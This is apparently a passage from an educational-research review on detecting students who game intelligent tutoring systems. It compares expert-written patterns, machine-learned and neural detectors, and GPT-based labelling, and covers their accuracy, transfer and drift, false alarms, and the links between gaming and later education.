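Researchers also use kappa to compare a detector's labels with a person's. On clips not used to develop them, the 13 patterns reached a kappa of 0.330, down from 0.430 on the development clips. They caught 53% of the gaming clips, and 31% of the clips they flagged were gaming. The kappa of 0.330 is well below the 0.86 between the two human coders in the 2026 think-aloud study, although those coders labelled different clips from a different system.

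Baker and de Carvalho's 2008 detector, trained on the same algebra clips, did worse, with a kappa of 0.218. But it took much less work to build, since nobody had to spend hours questioning an expert.

In 2019, Paquette and Baker combined the two approaches by giving a learning algorithm features based on the expert's remarks and letting it work out how to use them. The best hybrid reached a kappa of 0.376. It was a group of naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that treat each feature as separate evidence. Paquette and Baker judged the 13 patterns the easiest for people to understand, followed by the hybrid and then the 2008 detector.

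### Letting a network find the patterns

Pinto and Paquette wanted patterns as readable as the expert's without needing an expert to supply them. They took the 2014 features and used a convolutional neural network to find the combinations. This type of network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, along its input. Each filter covered three actions and had one number per feature for each action. If the numbers are all 0 or 1, a person can read the filter as a pattern, with a 1 for every feature that has to be present.

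A network won't normally settle on zeros and ones. During training, a network adjusts its numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, so Pinto and Paquette added penalties to the loss:

L = L(BCE) + γ₁L(bin) + γ₂L(min) + γ₃L(sub) + γ₄L(poss)

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and the γs set how much each of the others counts. L(bin) adds up |W² − W| over all the numbers W in the filters, so a W of 0 or 1 adds nothing and a W of 0.5 adds 0.25. L(min) penalizes filters that require many features at once. L(sub) stops a filter from requiring one action to be, say, both a hint request and a wrong answer, and L(poss) discourages other impossible mixtures of features.

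The last layer also counts only perfect matches. If a filter has 12 ones and a clip has 11 of those features in the right places, the match is 11/12, or about 0.92, and the layer reduces it almost to zero. If all 12 are in place, the match is 1 and the clip counts as gaming. Every detection can therefore be traced to a particular pattern, which a program can turn into a sentence for a teacher.

The constraints were so strict that the network kept getting stuck during training, so the researchers restarted it 50 times and kept the useful filters from each round. They collected 25,981 filters. Removing those that were copies or special cases of others left 210, and they used the best 132.

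| Detector for the algebra clips | Where its rules come from | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned, 2008 | labelled clips | 0.218 | 0.691 |
| Expert patterns, 2014 | an expert thinking aloud | 0.330 | not reported |
| Hybrid, 2019 | the expert's features and labelled clips | 0.376 | 0.876 |
| Neural network, 2025 | the expert's features and labelled clips | 0.319 | 0.847 |

The network did about as well as the 13 patterns, though the comparison with the older detectors may be slightly uneven because Pinto and Paquette left out the 15% of clips that weren't exactly five actions long. The network's kappa fell from 0.541 on its training clips to 0.319 on the test clips, a much bigger drop than the expert's patterns had shown. Some overfitting therefore seems likely, meaning that the network learned accidents of its training clips, although Pinto and Paquette concluded from the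 test result that it had not overfitted.

The published figures also illustrate what a kappa of about 0.32 would mean in practice. The 2,170 test clips contained about 135 cases of gaming. The network found about 57 of them and raised roughly 120 false alarms. Its accuracy was 91%, lower than the 94% it would have scored by never raising an alarm.

None of the network's patterns matched the expert's. They were much more specific, requiring 12 features on average, while the expert's three-action patterns required about five. A teacher can read a 12-feature pattern but may not see why those features together amount to gaming. Pinto and Paquette had not yet tested whether their explanations make sense to people, but planned experiments in which participants would try to predict the network's decisions.

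### Giving text replays to a language model

Text replays are text, so a language model might be able to label them without training on logs. Maier and Baker (2025) tested this in *Can GPT Detect Gaming the System in Text Replays?*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on clips from ASSISTments. Each prompt contained a definition of gaming, six labeled clips and one new clip to classify. Some prompts also described ten of the expert's patterns in words, and some asked the model to explain its answer. The test set had 1,050 clips, of which 59 were gaming.

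GPT-3.5 reached its highest kappa, 0.171, when the prompt included the patterns and didn't ask for an explanation. It caught 36 of the 59 gaming clips but also flagged about 200 of the others. GPT-4's highest kappa was 0.13. A version of the expert's rules, written for a different tutor, had scored 0.256 on the same data.

Adding the patterns helped GPT-3.5. Also asking it for an explanation made it label more clips as gaming. It missed 24% of the gaming clips instead of 39%, but it wrongly flagged 35% of the ordinary clips instead of 20%, and kappa fell to 0.112.

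Even these modest results may be slightly inflated. Maier and Baker chose to use six examples in the prompts after trying different numbers on a smaller set with 59 gaming clips. Only 59 gaming clips remained after they set aside the prompt examples, so the smaller set must have included every gaming clip in the final test.

Maier and Baker suggest that the models had probably seen very little text like this in training, so a format that is easy for a human coder may still be unfamiliar to a model. Both models were already old when the paper appeared in December 2025, and far weaker than those available a year later. Maier and Baker also proposed trying a model better at reasoning. The result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 couldn't replace a set of hand-written rules, but it is little evidence of what a current model could do with the same clips.

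Language methods fit more naturally when students write their answers in sentences. A 2023 detector for a mathematics game with open-ended questions used the text of students' answers, where gaming may appear as filler or nonsense. Its AUC averaged 0.815 on students whose answers were not in the training data.

### Why the test has to leave out whole students

To find out how well a detector works, researchers train it on part of their data and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different parts until every case has been in the test set once. The result depends on whether they leave out single actions, clips or whole students each time.

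Actions by the same student resemble one another. The 59 students in the algebra set produced an average of 176 clips each. Suppose one of them games constantly and also types unusually slowly. If a random quarter of the clips goes into the test set, about 132 of this student's clips stay in the training set, and the detector can learn to associate slow typing with gaming. It will then do well on the student's other 44 clips, but in a new class the same rule would label every slow typist as gaming.

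Leaving whole students out of the training data prevents this, because the detector is then tested on students it was not trained on, as it will be when a school uses it. The latent response model does this almost automatically, because it is trained to predict one number per student, so leaving out one case leaves out everything that student did.

Walonoski and Heffernan trained their model 850 times, each time on 849 observations, and tested it on the one left out. The 849 could include other observations of the same student, so their figure of 19%, already low, may be too high for students who weren't in the training data. Pinto and Paquette divided their clips so that each part had about the same share of gaming, but they don't mention keeping each student's clips in the same part.

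Researchers can also leak information through the choice of features. If they try hundreds of combinations and report the best cross-validated score, some of that score will be due to luck, even if they left out whole students every time. They can avoid this by setting some students aside before choosing anything and testing on them only once. Baker's group could hardly have done this with only 17 gamers in the whole study, but it later went back to the same schools and tested the detector on a new year's students.

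## How well gaming detectors hold up

A detector may work well on students from the same classes who were left out of its training data, but fail on next year's students, in another lesson, in another tutoring system or in a later version of the same one. Baker wrote in 2011 that leaving out whole classes or lessons can give stronger evidence than leaving out students, when researchers have enough data. Since 2005, researchers have tested detectors under each of these changes. One group also checked whether the students a detector flags learn less than others.

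### A new year's students

In 2004, a year after collecting the data for their first detector, Baker and colleagues repeated the scatterplot lesson at the same suburban schools. The new students came from the same kinds of classes, but they gamed 88% more often, and a smaller proportion of the gamers learned poorly. The researchers trained one detector on each year's students and ran it, unchanged, on the other year's. The table gives the AUCs.

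| Trained on | Tested on | Harmful gamers against non-gamers | Harmful gamers against harmless gamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 students | 2003 students | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 2003 students | 2004 students | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2004 students | 2004 students | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 2004 students | 2003 students | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Both detectors still distinguished gamers from non-gamers clearly better than chance on the other year's students, so much of what they had learned from one group also applied to the other.

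The detectors lost more of their ability to tell harmful gamers from harmless ones, so a school with new students could rely on that distinction much less than the 0.96 suggested. Part of the drop may have occurred even if students gamed in the same way, because the 0.96 came from so few gamers that it was probably too high by chance.

The observers also saw students teaching each other new ways to game. If a detector is trained before a trick spreads through a class, its training data won't include examples of that trick. Baker and colleagues expected that a detector would quickly become useless if the tutor's response to gaming gave students a reason to learn how to fool it. The tests in this section don't show how quickly this would happen, because researchers always ran the detectors on logs afterwards, so the students had no reason to hide their gaming from the detectors.

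### A new lesson

The 2004 students also used a geometry lesson on the surface area of solids. It came from the same curriculum as the scatterplot lesson and followed the same teaching principles, and the observers noticed no substantial difference in how students gamed the two. But when the researchers tested each detector on the other lesson, its performance could not be distinguished from guessing. The scatterplot detector's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.55, and the geometry detector's fell from 0.80 to 0.53.

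The features most useful for detecting gaming in one lesson correlated only weakly with gaming in the other, although both sets involved errors and runs of quick actions. The top six features for scatterplots had an average correlation of 0.06 with gaming in geometry, and the top six for geometry averaged 0.09 with gaming on scatterplots. The scatterplot lesson used more kinds of on-screen controls and led students through the steps in a more fixed order. An observer can recognise guessing in either lesson, but a feature such as "many errors on menu questions" depends on which questions in a lesson use menus.

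Baker and colleagues also wrote that the same students tended to game in both lessons. The correlation was weak (0.22), although even a strong correlation would look weaker with only a few brief observations per student. Quite a few students may have gamed in one lesson and not in the other.

Training on both lessons seemed to help at first, with AUCs of 0.82 for scatterplots and 0.77 for geometry. But when the researchers ran the combined detector on the 2003 students' scatterplot logs, it scored only 0.54. A detector trained on the 2004 scatterplot data alone had scored 0.77 on those logs, so adding a second lesson made the detector much worse on new students. The researchers called this surprising and couldn't explain it. With several hundred candidate features, the search may have found a combination that fit both sets of training logs by chance.

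As a workaround, they suggested training a separate detector for each of a few lessons in a year-long course. If the tutor could get students to stop gaming in those lessons, and the change lasted, the other lessons wouldn't need detectors. By 2008, Baker's group had reported that a new version of its detector worked on both new students and new lessons within Cognitive Tutor mathematics, which the 2005 version couldn't do. The new version still distinguished two kinds of gaming by how much students learned, so training it required tests before and after a lesson.

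### A new tutoring system

Detectors that transferred within one family of lessons didn't help anyone with a different tutoring system. In *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, Paquette, Baker and colleagues (2015) complained that researchers still had to start almost from scratch for each new system. They ran four detectors built for Cognitive Tutor Algebra, unchanged, on two other sets of logs. One detector consisted of the expert's 13 patterns. The other three were machine-learned hybrids that used the expert's features. The first relied mainly on sequences of features, the second counted how often features appeared in a clip, and the third combined the first two.

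Transfer to the scatterplot lesson was easier than transfer to ASSISTments, because the lesson ran on the same platform as the algebra tutor. ASSISTments first asks only for the final answer to a problem, and may break the problem into steps if the student gets it wrong. Many of its clips are therefore very short, and 73% had fewer than three actions. The researchers drew one sample with the usual mix of lengths and another with only clips of four actions or more, where gaming was more likely. The expert labelled 1,063 clips from the two samples before the software froze.

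The table gives each detector's kappa with the human labels. The scatterplot column covers only the clips on which two coders agreed.

| Detector | Algebra, where it was built | Scatterplots | ASSISTments, usual mix | ASSISTments, both samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's 13 patterns | 0.330 | 0.483 | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| Hybrid using sequences | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| Hybrid using counts | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.124 | 0.173 |
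| Combined hybrid | 0.457 | 0.438 | 0.121 | 0.235 |

On scatterplots, all four did about as well as on their original data, and the expert's patterns did better. This is more impressive because neither scatterplot coder was the expert whose reasoning the patterns copy. One coder marked 29 clips as gaming and the other marked 33, but they both marked only 19 of the same clips, for a kappa of about 0.6. The patterns' kappa was 0.46 with one coder and 0.48 with the other. A detector can't be expected to match both coders much better than they matched each other, so the patterns were closer to the practical limit than a kappa below 0.5 suggests.

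All the detectors did worse on ASSISTments, and the hybrids did worst on the sample with the usual mix of clips. That sample had only 18 gaming clips, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the combined hybrid's AUC on those clips was 0.892, nearly as high as its 0.901 on algebra. It still ranked the clips well, but its yes-or-no labels were poor, which suggests that its cutoff was wrong for the new system. If so, a school could fix much of the problem by labelling some local clips and moving the cutoff, without training a new detector. This wouldn't work for the hybrid based on sequences, because its AUC had fallen to 0.565.

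Among detectors built specifically for ASSISTments, the decision tree by Walonoski and Heffernan had a kappa of 0.181 on new data, and a detector from 2013 reached 0.370. The expert's patterns scored between the two without any training on ASSISTments, although the three figures come from different clips.

Some of the hybrids' apparent decline also comes from starting figures that made them look better than they were. Their algebra figures came from cross-validation, and the best hybrid in Paquette and Baker's 2019 study had a kappa of only 0.376 on the algebra clips. Paquette and Baker also tested Baker and de Carvalho's 2008 detector. According to Huang and colleagues, that detector performed unacceptably on new systems, much worse than the 13 patterns. The patterns generalised about as well as the 2019 hybrid or slightly better.

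So hand-written rules seem to be the safer choice for a system that has no labelled clips of its own. The evidence comes from three mathematics tutors with similar hints and feedback, and Paquette and colleagues noted that tutors that teach other subjects or help students differently might bring out different kinds of gaming. *A System-General Model for the Detection of Gaming the System Behavior* (Paquette, Baker and Moskal, 2018) presented a public detector for tutors made with CTAT, a toolkit for building tutoring systems. The detector can run while students work, so wrong flags can do more harm than they do in research.

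### The same tutor sixteen years later

Companies often re-estimate their mastery models, because the ordinary logs contain all the data required. Retraining a gaming detector requires new human labels, so a detector may run for years on old ones. In 2022, Levin, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, tested whether detectors trained on old labels stay accurate. They had 18,737 labelled clips from Cognitive Tutor Algebra in 2005 and labelled 594 more from its successor, MATHia, in 2021.

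The tutor changed considerably between 2005 and 2021. By 2021, MATHia made students wait a few seconds before requesting another hint, so the clearest sign of hint abuse in older logs, three requests in three seconds, could no longer occur. In 2005, any hint request on the first attempt at a step lowered the mastery estimate, but in 2021 only the bottom-out hint did. A right answer after the first hint now counted as fully correct, and one after a middle hint left the estimate unchanged. The set of errors that the tutor recognised as common mistakes had also changed.

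Levin and colleagues computed 153 features for every clip and trained four kinds of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. The decision tree was the closest to the original detector. A random forest combines many decision trees, and XGBoost, the newest of the four, builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. When the researchers trained and tested a model on data from the same year, they tested it on students whose clips were not in the training data.

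| Model | AUC, 2005 to 2005 | AUC, 2021 to 2021 | AUC, 2005 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.921 | 0.333 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.879 | 0.398 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.929 | 0.509 |
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.716 |

The decision tree performed almost as well after sixteen years, but the random forest trained on the old data was no better than guessing on the new data. XGBoost was worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.333, which means that it ranked an ordinary clip above a gaming clip two times out of three.

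Only 31 of the 2021 clips were gaming, so these figures are rough. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.61 to 0.82 for the old decision tree and about 0.25 to 0.42 for the old XGBoost model. The gap between the two is too big to be due to sampling chance. The XGBoost interval also lies entirely below 0.5, which suggests that something the model treated as a sign of gaming in 2005 had become a sign of honest work by 2021.

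Levin and colleagues looked for the cause in the features each model used. The old XGBoost model relied mostly on how the tutor had classified answers, including whether it had recognised an error as a common mistake. In 2005 an unrecognised error may have been a sign of guessing, but as designers added to the list of known mistakes, the same wrong answer could change from unrecognised to recognised. The old decision tree used a wider range of features, including whether the student was trying a step for the first time. Models trained on the 2021 data relied more on repeated actions on the same step, and the new XGBoost model also used time.

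This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because the interface, the lessons and the students all changed together. The researchers proposed labelling clips from just before and just after a single design change, which would show how much damage that change does. They called the problem "detector rot", after software rot, in which old software stops working as the systems around it change. Detector rot is harder to notice than broken software because the detector keeps producing labels.

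They concluded that schools and companies should be cautious about newer algorithms, or at least recheck them more often. Training on new data may be another remedy. In the middle column of the table, a random forest trained on part of the 594 new clips reached 0.929, far above any model trained on the 18,737 old clips, including the durable decision tree. With so few gaming clips, that result needs repeating on a larger sample. But if it is even roughly right, a company would do better to label a few hundred clips after every major redesign than to look for a model that never goes out of date.

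### Whether flagged students learn less

All the tests so far compare a detector's output with people's labels. But a student who games is by definition avoiding learning, so the students a detector flags most should tend to learn less. Huang, Dang and colleagues ran this check in *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (2023), on the 13 patterns that had done so well when moved between systems.

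They had logs from three experiments with an algebra tutor, each lasting four weeks. Every experiment compared the original tutor with a redesigned one. For each student, the researchers calculated the share of actions the patterns flagged and the normalised learning gain, which is the improvement divided by the most the student could have improved:

gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test)

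A student who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. In the first experiment, with 129 students, flags and gain were practically unrelated (rank correlation −0.02). The patterns also flagged 18% of actions, while earlier studies of other mathematics tutors had reported 3.5% and 6.8%.

The trouble came largely from one type of exercise, in which students matched parts of an algebraic expression to descriptions in words by choosing from drop-down menus. The patterns flagged far more actions on these problems, for nearly all students, than on problems where students wrote an expression in a text box or a table. Choosing another menu option takes little effort, and students who are honestly trying may do it to see what works.

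The menu problems came late in the original tutor, and stronger students reached them soonest, so they collected more flags. These students also scored higher on the post-test, and anyone who treated the flags as accurate would have concluded that gaming helps students learn.

One student's log shows how the patterns can go wrong. In a problem about buying a present, the student had to match each part of (3/5)x + 50 to its meaning. The student matched two easy parts correctly, then chose two wrong descriptions for (3/5)x, after 17 and 8 seconds, and two for x, after 11 and 12 seconds. Nine seconds later, the student correctly used the last of these descriptions for the whole expression. The patterns flagged all five actions after the two easy parts.

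That looks much more like working through a hard problem by elimination than like gaming. One reason for the flags is that several patterns include similar answers in a row. For menu options, the researchers counted two phrases as similar if they shared at least half of the shorter one's important words. Descriptions of the same story, all about money and a present, will often meet that threshold. The researchers deliberately picked a student with many flags who had learned a lot, so the case shows how false alarms arise but not how common they are.

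### Comparing students with what is normal

Huang and colleagues kept the patterns and added a statistical model on top of them. It predicts whether the patterns will flag an action from the situation the student is in, and treats what is left over as the student's own tendency to game. In the notation of the statistics program R, the formula is:

G ~ (1 | Student) + Format + Pretest + Pretest:Format + Opportunity + Opportunity:Format

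G is 1 if the patterns flag the action and 0 if they don't. Format is the type of problem, such as menu or table. Pretest is the student's score before using the tutor, and Opportunity is how many problems of that format the student has had so far. The terms with colons let the effects of pretest score and practice differ between formats. The model adds all the terms to get the log odds of a flag, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a flag.

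The term (1 | Student) gives each student a personal adjustment, θ, to those log odds. The student's gaming tendency is α = exp(θ). A student with α = 1 has the normal odds of being flagged in a given situation, and one with α = 2 has twice those odds.

The published coefficients for the first experiment imply that, for a student with an average pre-test score and an average amount of practice, the patterns will flag about 27% of actions on menu problems, 11% on text-box problems and 3% on table problems. Two such students can therefore have the same raw share of flagged actions but very different values of α. A share of 27% is normal for a student who has done only menu problems, so α is about 1. For a student who has done only table problems, the same share means that the odds of a flag are about 13 times the normal level. The model would actually give a less extreme figure, because it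 pulls estimates towards the average when it has little data on a student.

The table gives the rank correlations with learning gain before and after this adjustment.

| Experiment | Students | Patterns alone | Adjusted for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | 129 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Spring 2020 | 222 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Autumn 2021 | 99 | −0.29 | −0.36 |

The adjustment moved all three correlations in the expected direction, and all three were statistically significant after adjustment. The −0.18 is the weakest evidence because the researchers developed the model on the 2019 data, adding terms one at a time and checking each version against learning. The other two experiments are a fairer test because the researchers kept the same formula and re-estimated only its coefficients.

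Even so, the correlations are modest, and the improvement was uneven. Among the 2019 students who used the original tutor, the adjusted correlation was still −0.02. For that group, the researchers then dropped the patterns that went with higher learning in each format, which brought the correlation to −0.23. That proves little, because they used the same learning gains to choose which patterns to keep. As with the 2005 detector of harmful gaming, this also means the flags can't serve as independent evidence that gaming does harm.

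The adjustment was more clearly useful for judging the tutor itself. Going by the raw flags, the redesigned tutor increased gaming in 2019 and reduced it in 2020. In 2019 its students spent more of their time on menu-type problems than students using the original tutor, and in 2020 they spent much less. After the adjustment, gaming did not differ significantly between the two tutors in either year, so the mix of problems apparently caused both of the earlier results.

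Huang and colleagues also tested whether a detector picks out the same students on different material. They randomly split each student's problem formats into two halves and correlated students' gaming levels between the halves. With the patterns alone, the correlations in the three experiments were −0.20, 0.06 and 0.11, so a student who looked like a heavy gamer on some formats was no more likely to look like one on the rest. With the adjustment, they rose to 0.24, 0.25 and 0.32, which suggests that students differ somewhat in how inclined they are to game. The measured gaming levels are still far too unstable for a school to label a student as a gamer from one or two types of exercise.

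### What a single flag is worth

Suppose a school runs a detector on 1,000 clips, 50 of which (5%) actually show gaming. The detector catches 80% of these, giving 40 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 clips, giving 95 incorrect flags. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. These figures are invented, and they are more favourable than what several real detectors have achieved.

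The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common gaming is. If the same detector ran in a class where 20% of the clips were gaming, 160 of its 240 flags would be correct. If only 1% were gaming, 8 of its 107 flags would be correct. The detector's AUC could be the same in each case. So if the school reduces gaming, a larger share of the remaining flags will be false.

Adding up flags over time helps, up to a point. If two students have 20 clips each, and one never games while the other games in half of them, the first will get two flags on average and the second nine, so a weekly total separates them quite well. A rule that responds to a single flag would be useless, because the student who never games has an 88% chance of getting at least one.

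This calculation assumes that false alarms are random, but the menu problems show that they may not be. An honest student who spends a week on menu exercises could be falsely flagged many times, and adding up those flags would make the mistake look more certain. Comparing a student's flags with what is normal for the format corrects for this at the level of the student. Huang and colleagues proposed making the same comparison for single actions, so that the tutor would respond only when the patterns flagged a student where a typical student wouldn't be flagged, but they had not yet tested this.

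The harm from a false alarm depends on how the detection is used. In a researcher's data, it adds noise to an average. But when a tutor responds by interrupting a student who is working hard, Huang and colleagues argue that the interruption may disrupt learning and damage the student's trust in the system, and could even cause the disengagement it was supposed to prevent.

### Who gets the false alarms

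None of the studies in this section compared a detector's error rates between groups of students, for example by sex, ethnicity, disability or first language. In *Variations of Gaming Behaviors Across Populations of Students and Across Learning Environments*, Paquette and Baker (2017) examined whether different groups game in different ways. According to Huang and colleagues, they found that gaming varied more with the learning system than with the student population. That is mildly reassuring about using one detector in different schools. But even if two groups game in similar ways, a detector can raise more false alarms about one of them, perhaps because its members read more slowly or make more honest mistakes.

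On the menu problems, where the flags were least trustworthy, the patterns flagged students with low pre-test scores more often than others. Huang and colleagues suspect that these students were learning by trial and error, since they knew less and could easily try again. If so, the false alarms fell most heavily on the students who most needed to be left to work. But weaker students may also have gamed more, as they did in some earlier studies, and we can't tell from the logs alone which explanation is right.

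The adjusted model includes the pre-test score, so it treats the extra flags that weaker students tend to get as normal for them, whether those flags are false alarms or real gaming. This protects struggling students from unfair labels, but it could also hide real gaming among them. Researchers who want to see that gaming can leave out the pre-test terms.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to label many more clips and compare the detector's mistakes across student groups. The existing test sets are much too small. The 2021 MATHia sample had 31 gaming clips, so a group making up a tenth of the students would contribute about three.

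## Log studies of gaming, learning and later education

Researchers can run a gaming detector on years of old tutor logs from students whom nobody observed at the time. They then average the detector's output for each student and compare the averages with test scores or with records of what the students did later. This approach, known as discovery with models, can cover thousands of students, whereas the 2004 classroom study by Baker and colleagues had 70. That study found that gaming correlated with post-test scores about as strongly as prior knowledge did.

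Random mistakes by a gaming detector make the link between gaming and an outcome look weaker than it is. If a detector's scores correlate 0.6 with how much students really game, a true correlation of -0.40 between gaming and test scores will appear as about -0.24. Systematic mistakes can hide a link or create a false one, which may be why Huang and colleagues found no association between one detector's flags and learning.

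### Harm on the step and harm over the lesson

In *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning*, Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker (2009) asked whether immediate or aggregate harm explains why students who game or go off-task learn less. Harm is immediate when it affects learning from the step itself, since a student who clicks through to an answer may learn nothing from that step. Aggregate harm comes from getting through fewer steps, as when a student reads a magazine for a quarter of the lesson but may still learn normally from each step they do. For gaming, immediate harm seems more likely in principle, because gaming takes little time and may even let a student get through more steps than a classmate who doesn't game.

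Roll and colleagues' 2014 study of the geometry tutor linked help abuse on a step to worse results on later steps that needed the same skill. We would not expect that pattern if gaming did harm only by using up time.

Gong and colleagues reported in 2010 that learning was flat among students who gamed. This could mean that gamed steps teach nothing, but it could also reflect how tutors measure learning. Tutors usually count only the first action on each step, so a student who has learned to multiply out a bracket but still starts every step by asking for a hint looks the same in the log as a student who has learned nothing.

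Tests taken outside the tutor avoid this problem. Almeda and Baker, in *Predicting Student Participation in STEM Careers* (2020), cite a 2013 study by Pardos and colleagues in which students who gamed more did worse on later standardized exams. The link between gaming and low achievement therefore doesn't come only from how tutors score students, though it may still reflect differences between students who game and those who don't.

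### Measuring thought about the last hint

The result of Shih and colleagues on bottom-out hints complicates the idea that gamed steps teach nothing. Their estimate of a student's thinking time has two parts, because a student may look back over the answer after the tutor has accepted it, when the log is already timing the next step:

HINT = K + R

K measures the time a student spends thinking before typing. It is the student's median time from a bottom-out hint to a correct answer, minus the student's fastest time on any answer. That fastest time, about one second, is taken as the time needed for typing alone. R measures the time spent looking back. It is the student's median time on the step after a bottom-out hint, minus the median time on steps that followed work done without such a hint.

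Here are two invented students who click through the early hints equally fast.

| Seconds | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-out hint to correct answer | 9 | 2 |
| Fastest answer on any step | 1 | 1 |
| **K, thinking before typing** | **8** | **1** |
| Next step, after a bottom-out hint | 13 | 10 |
| Next step, after work without one | 10 | 10 |
| **R, looking back** | **3** | **0** |
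| **HINT** | **11** | **1** |

A rule based only on how quickly students reach the last hint would treat A and B alike. Their HINT scores are far apart, which suggests that A studied the answer as a worked example and B copied it. The method gives each student a score but sets no cutoff between abusers and learners, so anyone who wanted to classify students would have to choose one.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which half the students also had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem. The 0.48 correlation between HINT and learning gain mentioned earlier is for the 18 students who didn't have to. In the other half, Shih and colleagues could measure R more directly, from the time students spent on the justification, and the correlation was 0.41 among 19 students. Total time on the tutor predicted learning gain less well (0.23 in the first group), so HINT was measuring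 more than slowness.

The two ways of measuring gave similar results, which is encouraging, but the samples are tiny. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.02 to 0.77 for the first correlation and from about -0.05 to 0.73 for the second. The correlations also don't show that thinking about the hint caused the learning, since careful students may both think about hints and learn more. HINT was almost unrelated to the pre-test, but this is only weak evidence against prior knowledge as the explanation, because the pre-test had a floor effect: many students scored near the bottom, so it measured their knowledge poorly.

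Shih and colleagues also checked whether students who came to spend longer on these hints learned more. Among 15 students, the change in HINT correlated with gain at 0.38. This is harder to explain by fixed differences in carefulness. However, the change also correlated with the pre-test at 0.41, so the students who improved their habits tended to be those who started out knowing more.

If some fast clickers do learn from the last hint, a detector that flags them all will mix learners with copiers, and the average harm will look smaller than the harm to the copiers. A tutor that blocked access to the last hint might also deprive student A of a useful example. HINT is a median over many hints and isn't reliable for any single one, so a tutor can't use it to decide when to step in.

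### When trying again may be better than asking

Roll and colleagues (2014) also found that on steps where students had little skill, they benefited more from trying than from asking for help. Many detectors flag a run of wrong answers from a weak student as gaming, but the study suggests that some of those runs are useful practice.

This is plausible. A student who enters 6 in the blank in 65 = 10x + __, sees it rejected and then tries 16 has probably added 10 and 6 instead of multiplying them. The second error is informative, and the student may work out the rule from the two rejections. A hint about multiplying both terms may mean little to a student who doesn't yet see what the bracket is for.

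The result does not justify systematic guessing. Some attempts are considered ideas, but a student who types 10, 20, 30 and 40 within six seconds has no time to learn from any of the rejections. Together, the two findings suggest that students can learn from both hints and errors when they stop to think about them, so the time after a hint or an error is more informative than the number of hints or errors.

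### From middle school to college

San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*, followed students for much longer. They studied the logs of 3,747 middle-school students in New England who had used ASSISTments, mostly between 2004 and 2007. The students came from one urban district with many poor families and two mainly middle-class suburban districts. According to records from a national clearinghouse, 2,166 of the students (58%) had enrolled in college.

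The researchers ran detectors of gaming, off-task behaviour, boredom, confusion and concentration over 2.1 million logged actions. For gaming, they used the 2013 ASSISTments detector, which had an AUC of 0.802. They also estimated each student's knowledge and carelessness, where carelessness means getting a step wrong despite probably knowing the skill.

Students who later went to college had an average gaming score of 2.6%, against 4.1% for those who didn't. Average scores for off-task behaviour were nearly the same in both groups (30.0% and 30.4%). Gaming was a better sign of poor results than off-task behaviour was, even though it was much rarer.

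The researchers used logistic regression to measure the link. The model with gaming alone gave an odds ratio of 0.73, meaning that the predicted odds of enrolling were 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in gaming. In that model, a student with an average gaming score had about a 58% chance of enrolling, compared with about 50% for a student one standard deviation higher.

The table compares the odds ratio for each measure alone with its odds ratio in a model that included all nine measures. The ninth measure, off-task behaviour, had no clear link in either analysis.

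| Measure | Alone | With all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 1.84 | 2.13 |
| Estimated knowledge | 1.72 | 2.94 |
| Carelessness | 1.61 | 0.33 |
| Engaged concentration | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Amount of work done | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confusion | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| Boredom | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Gaming | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Once the model included the other measures, the link between gaming and enrolment almost vanished (p = 0.396). The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 1.06 for the odds ratio, which leaves room for a modest separate link but not one as strong as 0.73. The researchers dropped gaming, off-task behaviour and concentration from their final model, and its AUC stayed at 0.686. For a counsellor who already knows how well students do in the software, the gaming score adds essentially nothing to the prediction.

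Carelessness shows how a single column can mislead. Careless students were more likely to go to college, presumably because only students who know a skill can be careless with it, but among students with similar knowledge and results, the careless ones were much less likely to go. The first column therefore doesn't show that schools should encourage careless errors, and the 0.73 for gaming needs the same caution.

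San Pedro and colleagues nevertheless suggested that software which responds immediately to disengagement may have "unexpectedly large effects" on college enrolment. Their data can't support this for gaming. Later summaries have also reported the simple result and omitted the adjusted one. Almeda and Baker's, for example, lists gaming among the significant predictors of enrolment without mentioning that it dropped out of the final model.

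### Science and engineering careers

Almeda and Baker studied the later careers of 467 former ASSISTments students who had gone to college. In 2017, a research partner looked up their jobs on LinkedIn. Almeda and Baker classified 117 as having careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and the other 350, including anyone unemployed, as not.

The STEM group had lower gaming scores in middle school, 8.2% compared with 11.2%. Almeda and Baker report this difference as 0.33 standard deviations (Cohen's d), but their published means and standard deviations imply only about 0.25. They report a difference of 0.61 in estimated knowledge, while the same calculation gives about 0.47, so knowledge is the stronger predictor with either set of figures.

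When they added knowledge to the model, gaming was no longer a significant predictor (p = 0.536). Converted to the college study's scale, the odds ratio for gaming was about 0.75 alone and about 0.92 with knowledge included. But this study is much smaller, and the 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from about 0.71 to 1.20. That range is compatible with no separate link and with one as strong as the unadjusted figure, so the study alone is weak evidence either way.

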